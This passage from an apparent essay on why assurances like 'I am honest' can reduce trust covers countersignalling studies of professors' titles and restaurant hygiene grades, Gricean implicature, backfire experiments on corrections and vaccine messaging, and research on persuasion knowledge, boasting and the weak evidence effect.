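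Even with the cutoff at 1/3, silence is only one possible outcome. In another equilibrium, every lecturer with a doctorate mentions it, and the student takes silence to mean that the lecturer doesn't have one. The outcome can depend on where people start. In one of Harbaugh and To's examples, the cutoff is 0.4 and lecturers between 0.4 and 0.7 mention their doctorates at first. Students then think less of the doctorates they hear about, so lecturers above 0.64 stop mentioning theirs. The upper limit falls to 0.56 and then to 0.44, until nobody mentions a doctorate. If lecturers up to 0.9 had mentioned theirs at first, the rest would have joined in. So mentioning a doctorate can help a lecturer in one place and hurt her in another. Harbaugh and To suggest that this is why German academics have traditionally used "Herr Professor Doktor", while English doctors who become surgeons go from "Dr"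 back to "Mr".

### Professors' titles

Harbaugh and To tested the theory on 430 economics professors at California's state universities, all of whom had PhDs. Eight of the 26 departments had doctoral programmes. In 1987 at least 95% of full-time staff at the universities with doctoral programmes had PhDs, compared with an average of 72% at the others. A PhD therefore distinguished a professor more at the universities without doctoral programmes, and the theory predicts that professors there will use their titles more. The researchers phoned at odd hours and on holidays to hear the professors' voicemail greetings, and looked up their course syllabuses online.

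| Professors who used a title | No doctoral programme | Doctoral programme |
|---|---|---|
| Any title, voicemail | 33 of 120 (28%) | 5 of 130 (4%) |
| "Dr" or "PhD", voicemail | 10 of 120 (8%) | 1 of 130 (1%) |
| Any title, syllabus | 54 of 69 (78%) | 65 of 124 (52%) |
| "Dr" or "PhD", syllabus | 29 of 69 (42%) | 1 of 124 (1%) |

The differences for all titles combined remained significant when the researchers treated each university as a single observation. The 2018 version gives 29 of 70 and 1 of 124 for all titles on syllabuses, but those numbers match the earlier count of "Dr" and "PhD" alone, so the 2005 figures are probably more reliable.

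Harbaugh and To argue against the explanation that professors at universities with doctoral programmes left out their titles to save effort. They point out that "you have reached the office of" takes longer to say than "this is Professor", and that many professors took the trouble to write "Instructor" on a syllabus. The professors also didn't seem to mind titles, since greetings recorded for them by staff included one in 13 of 23 cases, with no difference between the two groups of universities. Another possible explanation is that professors at universities with doctoral programmes get more calls from other professors, who assume they have PhDs. Harbaugh and To count this as part of their theory, because a title is less impressive to callers who expect more.

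A rival explanation from psychology is that people display symbols of success to make up for success they feel they lack. Harmon-Jones, Schmeichel and Harmon-Jones (2009), in *Symbolic self-completion in academia*, applied this explanation to email signatures and found that professors with fewer publications and citations displayed more such symbols. On this account too, people display titles because they need them, but partly to reassure themselves, and they may not have thought about how readers will react.

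A professor can also need a title without being a worse professor. Harbaugh and To mention that younger professors and women used titles more often, which their theory predicts because both groups are less common among professors. A woman may say "Professor" because callers would otherwise take her for an assistant. A caller who thinks less of her for it is mistaken, because her need for the title comes from callers' assumptions rather than her ability.

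### Restaurants that kept quiet about an A

In October 2011 Maricopa County in Arizona began grading restaurants on hygiene from A to D and let them choose whether to have the grade posted online. Inspectors arrived unannounced, and managers had to decide before the inspection began. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) analysed the roughly 65,000 routine inspections that followed, up to March 2013, in *Incomplete Disclosure*.

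Managers agreed to disclosure in 58% of inspections. The rate was 66% for inspections that earned an A, 49% for those that earned a B and 30% for those that earned a C or D. If disclosure unravelled as it does in persuasion games, nearly every restaurant would have agreed.

Within grade A, however, the cleaner restaurants were less willing to post their grades. In data from the latest inspection of each of 19,719 establishments, 60% of A-grade establishments with no violations had agreed to post, compared with 67% of those with one to three minor violations. The cleaner half posted more often among the Bs (47% against 42%) and among the Cs and Ds combined (30% against 23%).

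Bederson and colleagues think the cleanest restaurants were countersignalling. An A doesn't separate a spotless kitchen from a fairly clean one, and spotless restaurants could expect diners to hear good things about them elsewhere. Yelp ratings fit this explanation. Among A restaurants with a Yelp listing, 67% of those that didn't post their grade had at least four stars, compared with 49% of those that did. Among B restaurants, the figures were 42% and 41%.

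They also considered several other explanations:

- **Trouble.** An employee may not have been able to find the manager in time. This could explain why many restaurants didn't post, but not why spotless ones posted less than slightly dirtier ones.
- **Fear of a bad result.** Managers had to agree before they knew the grade. But the As that kept quiet had, if anything, steadier records than the As that posted.
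- **Fear of setting a precedent.** A restaurant that posts an A now may look bad if it goes quiet later. But restaurants whose last posted grade was an A were more likely to post again.
- **Customers' attention.** Restaurants inspected in the first three months, when the scheme was in the news, posted more often. Allowing for this, and in some analyses for local competition, left a gap of three to five points between the spotless As and the others.
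- **What customers already knew.** A restaurant with a good reputation may not bother to post. But good reviews should then have discouraged Bs from posting as well, and they didn't.

The last of these is the hardest to rule out, because a spotless restaurant with a full dining room may not care about posting its grade. That would still mean that posting came from restaurants that needed it, but it wouldn't show that diners held posting against them. Bederson and colleagues had no data on how diners interpreted a missing grade, and they say nobody knows whether consumers can understand a countersignal.

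About 70% of the inspections that restaurants agreed to post earned an A, compared with 49% of the rest, so silence was not a good sign overall. Diners had reason to think better of a restaurant for not posting only if they already knew it deserved an A.

### From checkable news to bare words

None of this yet applies to a seller who just says "I am honest", because a dishonest seller can say that as easily as an honest one. Lecturers who don't have a doctorate, however, can't prove that they have one, and restaurants can't award themselves an A. The easier a trust seal is for a website to obtain, the more it resembles a bare claim of honesty.

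The job-interview example works only if applicants lose something by lying. Otherwise, Lows would claim good grades too, since that would get them 700 instead of 400. Only Highs would then be silent, so interviewers would put every silent applicant at 900, and everyone would stop mentioning grades.

The *False Modesty* example supports this view a little better. Anyone can make a bare claim, so it is like a doctorate with a cutoff of zero. The worst lecturer then has the most to gain from speaking, so a suspicious student will rate anyone who speaks at 0. Even the worst lecturer can expect 1/3 from staying silent, so nobody speaks. This gives a reason for the buyers' suspicion in the silent market described earlier, but markets where sellers do give assurances need another explanation.

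One way to fill the gap is to suppose that dishonest speakers lose something by lying after all. Customers may be angrier with a cheat who vouched for himself than with one who said nothing, and some people dislike lying. A fairly small loss can be enough to deter lying if listeners' other information is unreliable. In the version of the interview where the boss is sometimes wrong, Lows expect about 588 from silence, so a loss of about 113 would stop them lying. Many assurances also include something a listener can check, such as "we've been here since 1985", and the theory applies directly to that part.

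### Why people give assurances that lower their credibility

Middling speakers may have a good reason to keep giving assurances even if they know that assurances lower credibility. In the interview, a Medium who mentions good grades loses the chance of being taken for a High but avoids the risk of being taken for a Low, and gains 50 on average. An assurance can therefore disappoint some listeners and still be worth giving, but if it is only words, this works only when something stops the worst speakers from giving it too.

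Speakers also often address people who know different amounts about them. Harbaugh and To give the example of a professor who has to order name cards before knowing who will receive them. A stranger learns something useful from "Dr", but a colleague may wonder why the professor needs it. If this is right, people should vouch for themselves more when their audience knows less about them. The titles study is consistent with this prediction. At the universities with doctoral programmes, 52% of professors used a title on syllabuses, which are for students, but only 4% did in voicemail greetings, which colleagues also hear. Different habits in writing and speech could explain some of that gap.

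Some listeners may also be credulous, which could explain the pattern even when assurances are bare words. Suppose each buyer has heard something good about 80% of honest sellers and 20% of dishonest ones, and sellers don't know what a given buyer has heard. Of every 100 buyers, 70 are credulous and trust any seller who says "I am honest" or whom they have heard good things about. The other 30 are wary and know which kinds of seller tend to say it. Trust is worth 10 to a seller, as before.

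If only dishonest sellers give assurances, wary buyers will trust only sellers who stay silent. A seller who gives an assurance then wins the 70 credulous buyers but not the 30 wary ones. An honest seller does better by staying silent, which wins the 30 wary buyers and 80% of the credulous ones, or 86 in all. A dishonest seller who stays silent wins only 44 buyers, so giving an assurance is the better choice.

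| | Says "I am honest" | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honest seller | 7 | 8.6 |
| Dishonest seller | 7 | 4.4 |

So honest sellers keep quiet, dishonest ones give assurances, and wary buyers are right to distrust sellers who give them. The example includes no penalty for lying. The two kinds of seller behave differently because honest sellers already have the trust of most credulous buyers and would lose the wary ones by speaking. This pattern holds only when between about 56% and 83% of buyers are credulous. Below that range, dishonest sellers would do better to keep quiet too, and above it, honest sellers would also give assurances.

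In this market, 30% of buyers trust a seller they have heard nothing good about, and an assurance raises that share to 70%. When buyers have heard good things about the seller, an assurance lowers the share from 100% to 70%. An experiment that used only unknown sellers would therefore find that assurances increase trust, even though only dishonest sellers in this market choose to give them.

Some evidence suggests that receivers reason less carefully than senders. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a disclosure game in the laboratory and found that senders were typically more sophisticated than receivers, who paid too little attention to what silence meant. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because people who aren't suspicious enough of silence may still be suspicious of an assurance.

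Finally, speakers may misjudge how listeners will react, like the managers who expected privacy notices to reassure their customers. In the Pittsburgh experiment, Highs chose a good grade in 47 of their first 48 decisions with the informative test. They began to change only after seeing the salaries for each combination of grade and test result posted round after round. A car dealer gets much less feedback, since a customer who leaves without buying seldom explains why. A dealer who has learned what works on one group of customers may also be wrong about the next, because an announcement that helps where everyone makes it can hurt where nobody else does.

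## The view that an assurance brings the doubt to mind

A buyer who is thinking about a car's mileage and tyres may not think about being cheated until the seller says "I would never cheat you". On this view, the assurance does harm by raising a question that both sides had treated as settled. The buyer only has to notice that this seller thought honesty was worth mentioning, and doesn't need to know which kinds of seller say such things.

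### Why a remark needs a point

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how listeners get from what a speaker says to what the speaker must have in mind. Conversation is usually a joint effort, and people expect each other to say what the exchange needs at that point. Grice called this the cooperative principle and divided it into four groups of maxims:

- **Quantity.** Say as much as the exchange needs, and no more.
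- **Quality.** Don't say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation.** Be relevant.
- **Manner.** Be clear, brief and orderly.

People expect the same of practical help. If you are mending a car and need four screws, you expect a helper to hand you four, not two or six. Grice wasn't sure that "no more" needed its own maxim, because surplus information is usually also irrelevant.

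Listeners usually keep assuming that a speaker is cooperating even when a remark seems to break a maxim. In Grice's example, A asks B how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. B replies that the friend is doing quite well and likes his colleagues, and adds that "he hasn't been to prison yet". Nobody had mentioned prison, so the last part looks irrelevant. But A has no sign that B has stopped cooperating, and the remark would be relevant if B thought the friend might be tempted to steal. B also knows that A can work this out. So B has conveyed that the friend is potentially dishonest while saying only that he hasn't been to prison. Grice called this kind of suggestion an implicature.

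### The captain who was sober today

Linguists often illustrate implicature with an old joke about a ship's log. The *Bruce Herald*, a New Zealand newspaper, printed a version in 1891 as *Truth in the Ship's Log*. A mate who hardly ever drinks gets drunk, and the captain records it. The mate asks him to take the entry out, but the captain answers that it is true and had better stand. The next day the captain finds that the mate has written in the log that the captain has been sober all day. The captain, who is sober every day, is furious, and the mate replies that the entry is true and had better stand.

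Someone who opens the log at that page might reason as follows:

1. The mate has written that the captain was sober today.
2. People use a log to record what a reader could not have assumed, such as a storm or a change of course.
3. A reader would have assumed that the captain was sober. If he always is, the entry tells the reader nothing.
4. The mate presumably had some reason for writing it.
5. The entry would be worth making if the captain were usually drunk.
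6. So the captain is usually drunk.

The textbook chapter *Sometimes we mean more than we say*, from the online library LibreTexts, points out that the mate used a true, favorable statement to communicate something false and unfavorable. The captain can't have the entry struck out without giving up the rule he just applied to the mate.

The argument can go wrong at the fifth step, because the mate might have had some other reason for writing the entry. Anyone who has read the previous day's entry will guess that he was retaliating. The ship's owner, reading only the one page, doesn't have that explanation and may consider replacing the captain.

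### What a buyer can infer from "I am honest"

A buyer who had taken the seller's honesty for granted learns nothing new from "I am honest," and may conclude that the seller must have had some reason to say it. Perhaps a customer has complained, which would count against this particular seller. But the seller may only think the buyer seems distrustful, or know that car dealers in general have a bad name, and neither of those reasons counts against the seller.

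Unlike the seller, however, the mate wants readers to draw the unflattering conclusion. In Grice's strict sense, an implicature is something the speaker intends the listener to think, or is at least willing to let them think. The buyer is instead drawing a conclusion from something the seller has let slip.

Grice discusses a case in which A wants to know whether something is true, and B says that it is, adds that it is certain, and gives the evidence. If A takes the extra information to be deliberate, B has hinted that the matter is controversial. If A takes it to be unintentional, A may begin to doubt that B is as certain as B claims, which Grice illustrates with the line about the lady who protests too much.

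Assurances seem to share two of the properties that Grice attributes to implicatures. Rewording usually doesn't remove an implicature, so "I'm a straight dealer" and "you can rely on me" should raise the same question as "I am honest". A speaker can also cancel an implicature. A dealer who adds "I say this to everybody, because people worry about dealers" gives the buyer a harmless reason for the assurance, if the buyer believes it.

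An assurance can lower trust even if honest and dishonest sellers in the same position are equally likely to give one. Suppose customers have accused 500 of 10,000 sellers of cheating. Half of those 500 are honest, compared with 95% of the rest. The accused sellers have the accusation on their minds, and 40% of them volunteer an assurance, whether or not they are honest. Only 5% of the others do.

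| | Sellers | Give an assurance | Honest sellers among those who give one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accused by a customer | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Never accused | 9,500 | 475 | 451 |
| All sellers | 10,000 | 675 | 551 |

After hearing an assurance, the buyer raises their estimate of the chance that somebody has accused the seller from 5% to about 30%, and their trust in the seller falls from about 93% to about 82%. A buyer who already knew about the accusation would learn nothing from the assurance, so their trust would stay at 50%.

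This also suggests why such sellers offer assurances at all. A seller who has spent the week worrying about a complaint may assume that the buyer has heard about it too. The seller then means "I would never cheat you" as an answer to the complaint, but the buyer doesn't know what prompted it.

### A reminder or an inference

An assurance could also bring a doubt to mind even if the listener doesn't reason about the speaker. The word "cheat" in "I would never cheat you" may be enough to make a buyer think about cheating, regardless of who says it or why. A sign saying "beware of pickpockets" similarly makes people check for their wallets.

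The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| | If the assurance works as a reminder | If the listener infers why the speaker spoke |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker has an obvious, harmless reason to raise the subject | Trust still falls | Trust doesn't fall |
| The assurance doesn't name the danger ("you can rely on me") | Trust hardly falls | Trust still falls |
| The listener remembers the subject but forgets who raised it | The doubt remains | The doubt loses its basis |

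Both could happen in the same conversation, but they call for different remedies, because a speaker can more easily avoid using an alarming word than avoid seeming to have something to answer.

### Headlines that nobody needed

In 1992 the psychologists Deborah Gruenfeld and Robert Wyer published a test of how people respond to statements that tell them nothing new. Participants read statements, supposedly from newspapers or reference volumes, that either affirmed or denied claims hardly anyone believed. One headline said that members of the US Senate belonged to the Ku Klux Klan, and its counterpart said that they did not. Participants then estimated how likely the claims were to be true.

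People who had read the affirmations believed the claims more than control groups did, and so did people who had read the denials, although nobody had given them any evidence for the claims. When the denials came from a newspaper, this boomerang effect was nearly as large as the effect of affirming the claim. The denials also increased belief in related claims that would have supported the one in the headline.

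Wyer (2005), in *Belief Formation, Organization, and Change*, explains the result in Grice's terms. People expect a newspaper to tell them something new. When a headline denied something participants already thought was false, they wondered why anyone had printed it and supposed there might be a reason they hadn't heard about. The source matters on this account because reference works state many things their readers already know.

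The part of the experiment closest to "I am honest" tested affirmations of things participants already thought true. These also had a boomerang effect, lowering participants' belief. This is hard to explain as the effect of a reminder, because an affirmation doesn't have to mention anything alarming, and repeating a claim usually makes people a little more inclined to believe it by making it feel familiar. The result makes more sense if readers were asking themselves why anybody had bothered to affirm something so obvious.

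Another result fits less well. When Gruenfeld and Wyer explicitly asked participants to consider the implications of what they had read, the denials no longer had any effect. If the boomerang effect came from careful reasoning, more thought should have strengthened it. Perhaps readers form a quick suspicion that doesn't survive a closer look, since a newspaper's denial hardly makes it more plausible that senators belong to the Klan. Or perhaps the instruction shifted their attention from the newspaper's reasons for printing the headline to the claim itself. In either case, a buyer who stops to think about an assurance may hold it against the seller less than one who is busy inspecting the car.

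People seem to need little thought to notice that a statement is obvious. In an experiment that Wyer and Gabriel Radvansky reported in 1999, participants read, for example, that Jane Fonda had acted in a movie, played professional basketball or ridden a motorcycle. They judged the clearly true and clearly false statements about as quickly as they understood them, but took much longer to judge the uncertain ones, such as the one about the motorcycle, than to understand them.

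A stranger's honesty is an open question, more like the motorcycle than the movie, so a stranger who says "I am honest" needn't puzzle anybody. The same words from an old friend would be very odd. This view therefore implies that an assurance can do the most harm where trust was most secure. The earlier arithmetic gave the opposite result, because a high starting level of trust limited the fall, but it used the same likelihood ratio at every level of trust. If a friend would say "I am honest" only when something was wrong, the ratio is much lower for a friend than for a stranger.

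Wyer also describes an effect that could help the speaker. Favourable statements about oneself often break the norm of modesty, so listeners think about why the speaker made them. This makes the statements easier to remember, and Wyer suggests that people may then be more likely to use them when they later form a belief. A buyer put off by "I am honest" on Monday might by Friday remember only that the seller had some connection with honesty.

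*Diana Was Not Involved in the 9/11 Terrorist Attacks!* builds on Gruenfeld and Wyer's experiment. Participants rated the plausibility of 24 statements, eight of them related to conspiracy theories, first with no source and then with the statements attributed to either a newspaper that people considered serious or a less credible free one. The effects, which the researchers discuss as boomerang effects, depended on how informative the statements were. Participants found the official versions of events more plausible than the conspiracy theories, so most of them would have learned nothing new from a headline clearing Princess Diana.

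This is weaker evidence than a comparison between separate groups would provide. When people rate the same statement twice, their second ratings tend to be less extreme because chance contributed to the first. The rating of a statement that began near the top of the scale could therefore fall even if nobody wondered why a newspaper had printed it.

Both experiments also used headlines about other people, so a newspaper that cleared the Senate, for example, wasn't vouching for itself. A seller who says "I am honest" has something to gain, which may give the buyer a further reason to be wary.

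### Saying that a vaccine carries no risk

Cornelia Betsch and Katharina Sachse (2012) studied how firmly a reassurance should deny a danger. According to the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, they recruited 115 people online, with an average age of 34, of whom about a third were men and 43% had children. Participants imagined that they had an eight-month-old baby and read about an invented illness, *Phyxolitis pulmonis*, against which their paediatrician recommended a vaccine. They then read warnings supposedly from the internet, such as a claim that multiple vaccines overwhelm a baby's immune system.

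Finally, they read statements that played down the risks. Half of the participants read mild versions, one of which said there was "only sporadic evidence" that having several vaccinations could overwhelm a child's immune system. The other half read strong versions, which said there was "no evidence" of this.

People who read the strong version saw more risk in vaccination than those who read the mild one, and were less inclined to vaccinate the imaginary baby, even though the strong version, taken literally, describes a safer vaccine. The difference was greater among people who preferred complementary medicine. Being a parent in real life made no difference.

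The second experiment, with 119 people, attributed the statements either to a pharmaceutical company, which people tend to distrust, or to a government health department, which they tend to trust. The strong version again did worse than the mild one, but only when it came from the company. Nicholson concluded in the *Scientific American* podcast *When Pro-Vaccine Messaging Backfires* that "a softer sell may make a harder impression". That goes too far as general advice, since the strong version did no worse when it came from the health department.

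Betsch and Sachse offered two possible explanations. A flat denial may draw attention to the risk, or people who disagree with a claim may argue back harder when it is put more strongly. The experiments couldn't show which was right. But they are evidence against the idea that the denial simply reminds people of the risk, because all the participants had just read that vaccines were dangerous, and both versions mentioned an overwhelmed immune system. Grice's remark about volunteered certainty fits better. A drug company that rules out any risk sounds more certain than it could be, while one that admits to "sporadic evidence" has conceded something it would rather have left out.

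These statements answered warnings that participants had just read, so they weren't unprompted. The comparison between strong and mild versions also doesn't show that a strong reassurance is worse than none. The samples were small, with about 30 people for each combination of wording and source in the second experiment. For a car dealer, the experiments are more relevant to how to word an assurance than to whether to give one. "There's nothing wrong with this car" may do worse than "there's not much wrong with it", especially if the buyer distrusts dealers. Betsch and Sachse likewise advise organisations to use moderate wording if they don't know how much the public trusts them.

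### Backfires that failed to replicate

Researchers who study corrections of false claims use the term "backfire effects" for boomerang effects, and many of the best-known ones have not held up. Swire-Thompson (2022) reports a consensus that backfire effects occur only in limited circumstances, and distinguishes two types. In a worldview backfire, people reject a correction because it clashes with their beliefs, and then hold those beliefs more firmly. In a familiarity backfire, repeating a false claim to correct it makes the claim more believable. Swire-Thompson also examined whether some backfires come from unreliable survey questions, which people answer differently each time.

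Several of the early examples involved vaccines. The Psychologist described a trial in which messages debunking the supposed link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced some false beliefs but made people less willing to vaccinate. In 2017 Sara Pluviano and colleagues found that a leaflet that listed vaccine myths beside the facts increased belief in the myths, and in 2019 they found the same among parents.

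Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson, in *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, repeated the 2017 experiment with a larger sample and added a condition that only listed the myths and labelled them false. This condition should have been the most likely to backfire through familiarity. They tested participants immediately and again a week later. The leaflet with myths and facts reduced false beliefs, the list of myths made no significant difference, and no condition backfired at either time, even among parents or people with stronger anti-vaccine attitudes. Ecker and colleagues think the original result may have been a fluke of a small sample. The Italians who took part may also have influenced it, because they were tested in 2016, when Italy was debating compulsory vaccination.

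This is strong evidence against the idea that mentioning a danger is enough to make people believe in it. If a list of nothing but myths doesn't spread them, the word "cheat" in "I would never cheat you" probably does little damage by itself. The evidence is much weaker on what listeners infer from a speaker's reasons for speaking, because people already know that vaccines are disputed and don't have to wonder why a health organisation is correcting myths about them.

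Betsch and Sachse's result is more open to doubt because it was strongest among people who distrusted the source or preferred complementary medicine, as a worldview backfire would be. Betsch and Philipp Schmid later ran a large study and found no worldview backfire from debunking vaccine misinformation. That doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which compared two strengths of reassurance rather than a correction with no correction. But it is a reason to repeat those experiments with more participants before relying on their result.

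The findings most relevant to assurances concern corrections of claims the reader has never seen. In *Correcting the unknown*, Autry and Duarte (2021) had people read stories that said, for example, that a car "was not blue", though nobody had suggested that it was. In their first experiment, which used one story, such corrections made readers more likely to rely on the false detail than if the story had not mentioned it. In the second, which used six stories, the difference was not statistically significant.

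A later series of three experiments, with 1,156 people in total, used news reports in which the correction concerned something important. One report said that a football club had dropped its star player, and that this was not because of a failed drug test. The first two experiments found no backfire, immediately or after a week. The researchers had deliberately chosen reports in which the correction didn't seem odd. This made the experiments a good test of familiarity, but it removed the oddness that would lead a reader to ask why anybody was denying a drug test.

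The third experiment included corrections that people were inclined to doubt, such as a city spokesperson's statement that a budget deficit had nothing to do with the cost of a new stadium. When readers explained the deficit in their own words, those who had seen the denial blamed the stadium more often than those who hadn't. One wrote that since the city said it wasn't the stadium, it probably was. On rating scales, though, the denial made no difference. Written answers are a biased measure here, because few readers mention a stadium unless they have read about one in the report.

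Thomas and Autry (2024), in *Unlicensed Corrections Violate the Gricean Maxims of Communication*, then varied whether the context gave any reason for the correction. Participants read text messages about the meanings of unfamiliar words. When a message said what a word did not mean, and nothing in the exchange gave a reason for saying so, participants used the wrong meaning more often than people who had received no information at all. Thomas and Autry suggest that such a correction breaks Grice's maxims, and that this may explain why only some studies find that corrections backfire. Their explanation would be better supported if a laboratory unconnected with Autry obtained the same result. Learning what a made-up word means also differs greatly from deciding whether to trust a car dealer.

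## The view that an assurance shows a wish to persuade

A buyer who wonders why a seller has brought up honesty may assume the most obvious reason, that the seller wants to make a sale. On this view, the buyer sees "I would never cheat you" as a sales technique and thinks less of the seller for using it.

Buyers already know that car dealers want to sell cars, so this view explains a loss of credibility only if the buyer learns something more from the assurance, such as how badly this dealer wants the sale or what the dealer will do to get it. An assurance may therefore do the most harm when the listener hadn't thought of the speaker as a persuader. If a friend recommends an investment over dinner and adds "you know I'd never steer you wrong", the listener may begin to wonder whether the friend is earning a commission.

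### Recognising a sales technique

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders, which they called persuasion knowledge. According to the textbook notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, it includes beliefs about what marketers want, which tactics they use, and whether those tactics are effective and fair. People also use this knowledge when they persuade others.

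Friestad and Wright thought that an action changes its meaning once people see it as a tactic. Suppose a car dealer asks a customer about her children, and she takes this for friendliness. She then learns that the dealership trains its staff to ask, because customers who have chatted about their families are less likely to walk out. The next time a dealer asks, she will probably pay less attention to the question and more to the dealer. She may admire his skill or decide that he is manipulating her.

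Recognising a tactic doesn't always make people distrustful. Most customers know that a free test drive is meant to sell them the car, and few resent it. Experiments in *An Examination of Mediation* found that consumers recognise sales tactics designed to influence their thoughts and feelings. But the persuasion knowledge model doesn't specify whether a buyer who recognises an assurance as a tactic will think it fair. Even after the three decades of research that Isaac and Calder (2025) review in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, the model is compatible with a rise in trust, a fall or no change, so predicting the effect requires more specific accounts.

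### Suspicion without proof

The social psychologist Steven Fein and his colleagues studied what happens when people merely suspect a hidden motive. They adapted an experiment in which participants read an essay, learn that the writer was assigned a side, and then estimate what the writer thinks. As Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) explain, an essay should reveal its writer's opinion only if the writer was free to choose a side. Yet participants tend to assume that writers believe what they were told to argue. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias, and many experiments have found it.

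In 1990 Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller gave some readers a different reason for doubt by telling them that the writer had chosen his side freely, but that his professor held strong views on the same side. Readers who knew that the writer had been assigned his side still tended to think he held the opinion in the essay, but those who knew about the professor did not.

This result is surprising because an assignment fully explains why a student argued for something, while a wish to please the professor is only a possible explanation. Later experiments suggested that suspicious readers think harder about what might have caused someone's behaviour. They put off judging the person, but were willing to draw strong conclusions again once they learned something that made the other explanations less plausible. Similarly, a buyer who is suspicious of a dealer's praise for a car might start to believe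 it after learning that the dealer earns the same whichever car the buyer chooses.

Fein and Hilton found that suspicion can make people think less of someone, as well as put off judging them. An assurance that arouses suspicion can therefore do harm. In three further experiments, the circumstances gave some participants a reason to suspect a person's motives. Those participants saw the person more negatively, even when they weren't convinced that an ulterior motive had affected the behaviour. This happened particularly when they thought the person's actions could affect them, as a car buyer about to hand over several thousand pounds would. The buyer might like and trust the seller less without ever concluding that the seller has lied.

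In Fein's experiments, however, the suspicion came from the circumstances, not from a statement such as "I am honest". The experiments show how suspicion affects people once they have it. Salerno et al. (2025) point out that researchers know very little about what makes people suspicious, though behaviour that violates expectations is a likely trigger. An assurance from a friend might well violate expectations, but one from a car dealer might not, because many people expect dealers to talk like that.

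### Sellers who boast

*Impression management attenuates the effect of ability on trust in economic exchange* (Reimann, Hüller and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiments on how self-praise affects trust, with 5,606 people tested online and another 101,520 in a field experiment on Facebook. Impression management means trying to control how others see you, and in most of the experiments it took the form of boasting.

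In the first experiment, participants imagined that they had found a good offer for a television on a slightly suspicious website. They saw customer reviews that averaged either two or four stars. Half of them then imagined contacting the seller and read his reply, while the other half solved an anagram. The seller wrote that he had earned so much money that he did not need to "scam people", that he had always delivered as promised, that he was the best, and that he had never failed in his life.

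Another experiment concerned a newly hired vice president, Jamie Smith, who emailed the company's managers about cutting costs. The job required ten years' experience, and Smith had either six years or none. In one version of the email, Smith also claimed to be the best person for the job, an expert at everything and a blessing for the company.

| | Better reviews or more experience: no boast | Boast | Worse reviews or no experience: no boast | Boast |
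|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in television seller, 1 to 7 (596 people) | 3.98 | 2.42 | 2.00 | 1.61 |
| Trust in vice president, 1 to 7 (477 people) | 4.09 | 2.97 | 3.06 | 2.52 |
| Advance payment to television seller, out of an imaginary $300 (1,608 people) | $29.87 | $20.76 | $11.77 | $12.07 |
| Trust in television seller, repeated with extra questions (401 people) | 2.79 | 1.66 | 2.07 | 1.61 |

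Boasting reduced trust in the better-regarded party more in every case. This may be partly because people already trusted the badly reviewed seller so little that their trust could hardly fall further. The vice president's case is more informative because trust in the inexperienced Smith began at 3.06 and could have fallen a long way. It fell by about half a point, compared with more than one point for the experienced Smith.

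Reimann and colleagues think people hold capable sellers to higher standards and so are more disappointed when those sellers are immodest. The results also fit countersignalling, since a seller with excellent reviews has less need to praise himself. Boasters may not actually be less capable. In a survey of 820 people, Reimann and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.01) between how able people considered themselves and how much they said they promoted themselves at work.

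In the repeated experiment, participants also rated the seller's benevolence (whether he had the buyer's interests in mind) and integrity (including whether he was honest). Without a boast, good reviews raised these ratings by 0.61 and 0.69 points, respectively. With a boast, the changes were −0.01 and 0.18. In the researchers' statistical model, the two ratings accounted for about three-quarters of the extra trust that the well-reviewed seller lost. This suggests that a boast about competence can make people doubt a seller's character. But participants rated trust, benevolence and integrity in one sitting, and "this seller is honest" is nearly the same statement as "I trust this seller", so the experiment can't show that the doubts about character came first.

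On Facebook, the researchers showed a hundred thousand people an advertisement for a coffee machine with a rating of four stars. One version added that the company was the best "on the whole planet" and invited readers to pay homage to its greatness. Of the people who saw this version, 0.056% clicked on it, compared with 0.091% for the plain one. If the two groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 28 clicks against 46, so the result depends on about 75 clicks. The difference was just significant (p = 0.046), but on four other ways of counting clicks it fell just short of significance (p between 0.057 and 0.063). Some users may also have ignored the boastful version because it was silly.

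These results support only limited conclusions. Reimann and colleagues designed the messages as boasts about ability, but only the vice president's email and the Facebook advertisement are purely that. The television seller's message begins with something much closer to an assurance of honesty, and the experiments can't separate its effect from that of the bragging. His message was also a reply to a buyer, and the control group saw no reply, so a polite and modest message might have done better or worse than silence. He also boasted more wildly than most sellers do.

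Another experiment supports the idea that buyers object to pressure in general. The seller told the buyer to hurry up or he would sell to someone "more qualified". Trust in the well-reviewed seller fell from 2.87 to 1.39, although he hadn't praised his honesty or skill beyond saying he was in demand.

Onlookers can predict that boasting will make a seller less trusted. Reimann and colleagues gave 528 people a dollar each to bet on which of four sellers of televisions others would trust most. On average, they put 78 cents on the well-reviewed seller who didn't boast and 17 cents on the well-reviewed one who did. Speakers would presumably boast less if they could predict listeners' reactions as well as onlookers can.

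### Why a weak argument can be worse than none

A buyer who knows that a seller is trying to persuade can also learn from how little the seller has offered. Suppose a prosecutor who has had months to prepare calls only one witness, who saw the defendant somewhere near the crime. The testimony alone is slight evidence of guilt. But jurors may reason that a prosecutor with stronger evidence would have used it, and become more inclined to acquit. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect.

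Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, studied it with a game called the Stick Contest. A judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is more or less than five inches. A contestant who can see all five shows the judge one of them. The judge knows that this contestant wins if the verdict is "longer".

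Suppose the contestant shows a six-inch stick, and every length was equally likely beforehand. A judge who takes the stick at face value will expect the other four to average five inches, so the average of all five is (6 + 4 × 5)/5 = 5.2 inches, which slightly favours "longer". A judge who assumes that the contestant has shown the longest stick will expect the other four to average about 3.5 inches, since they are all shorter than six. The average of all five is then (6 + 4 × 3.5)/5 = 4 inches, which favours "shorter".

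| Stick shown | Expected average if the judge takes it at face value | Expected average if the judge assumes it is the longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 7 inches | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 8 inches | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 9 inches | 5.8 | 5.8 |

So a stick has to be nearly eight inches long to help the contestant with a suspicious judge, even though any stick over five inches is, on its face, evidence for "longer".

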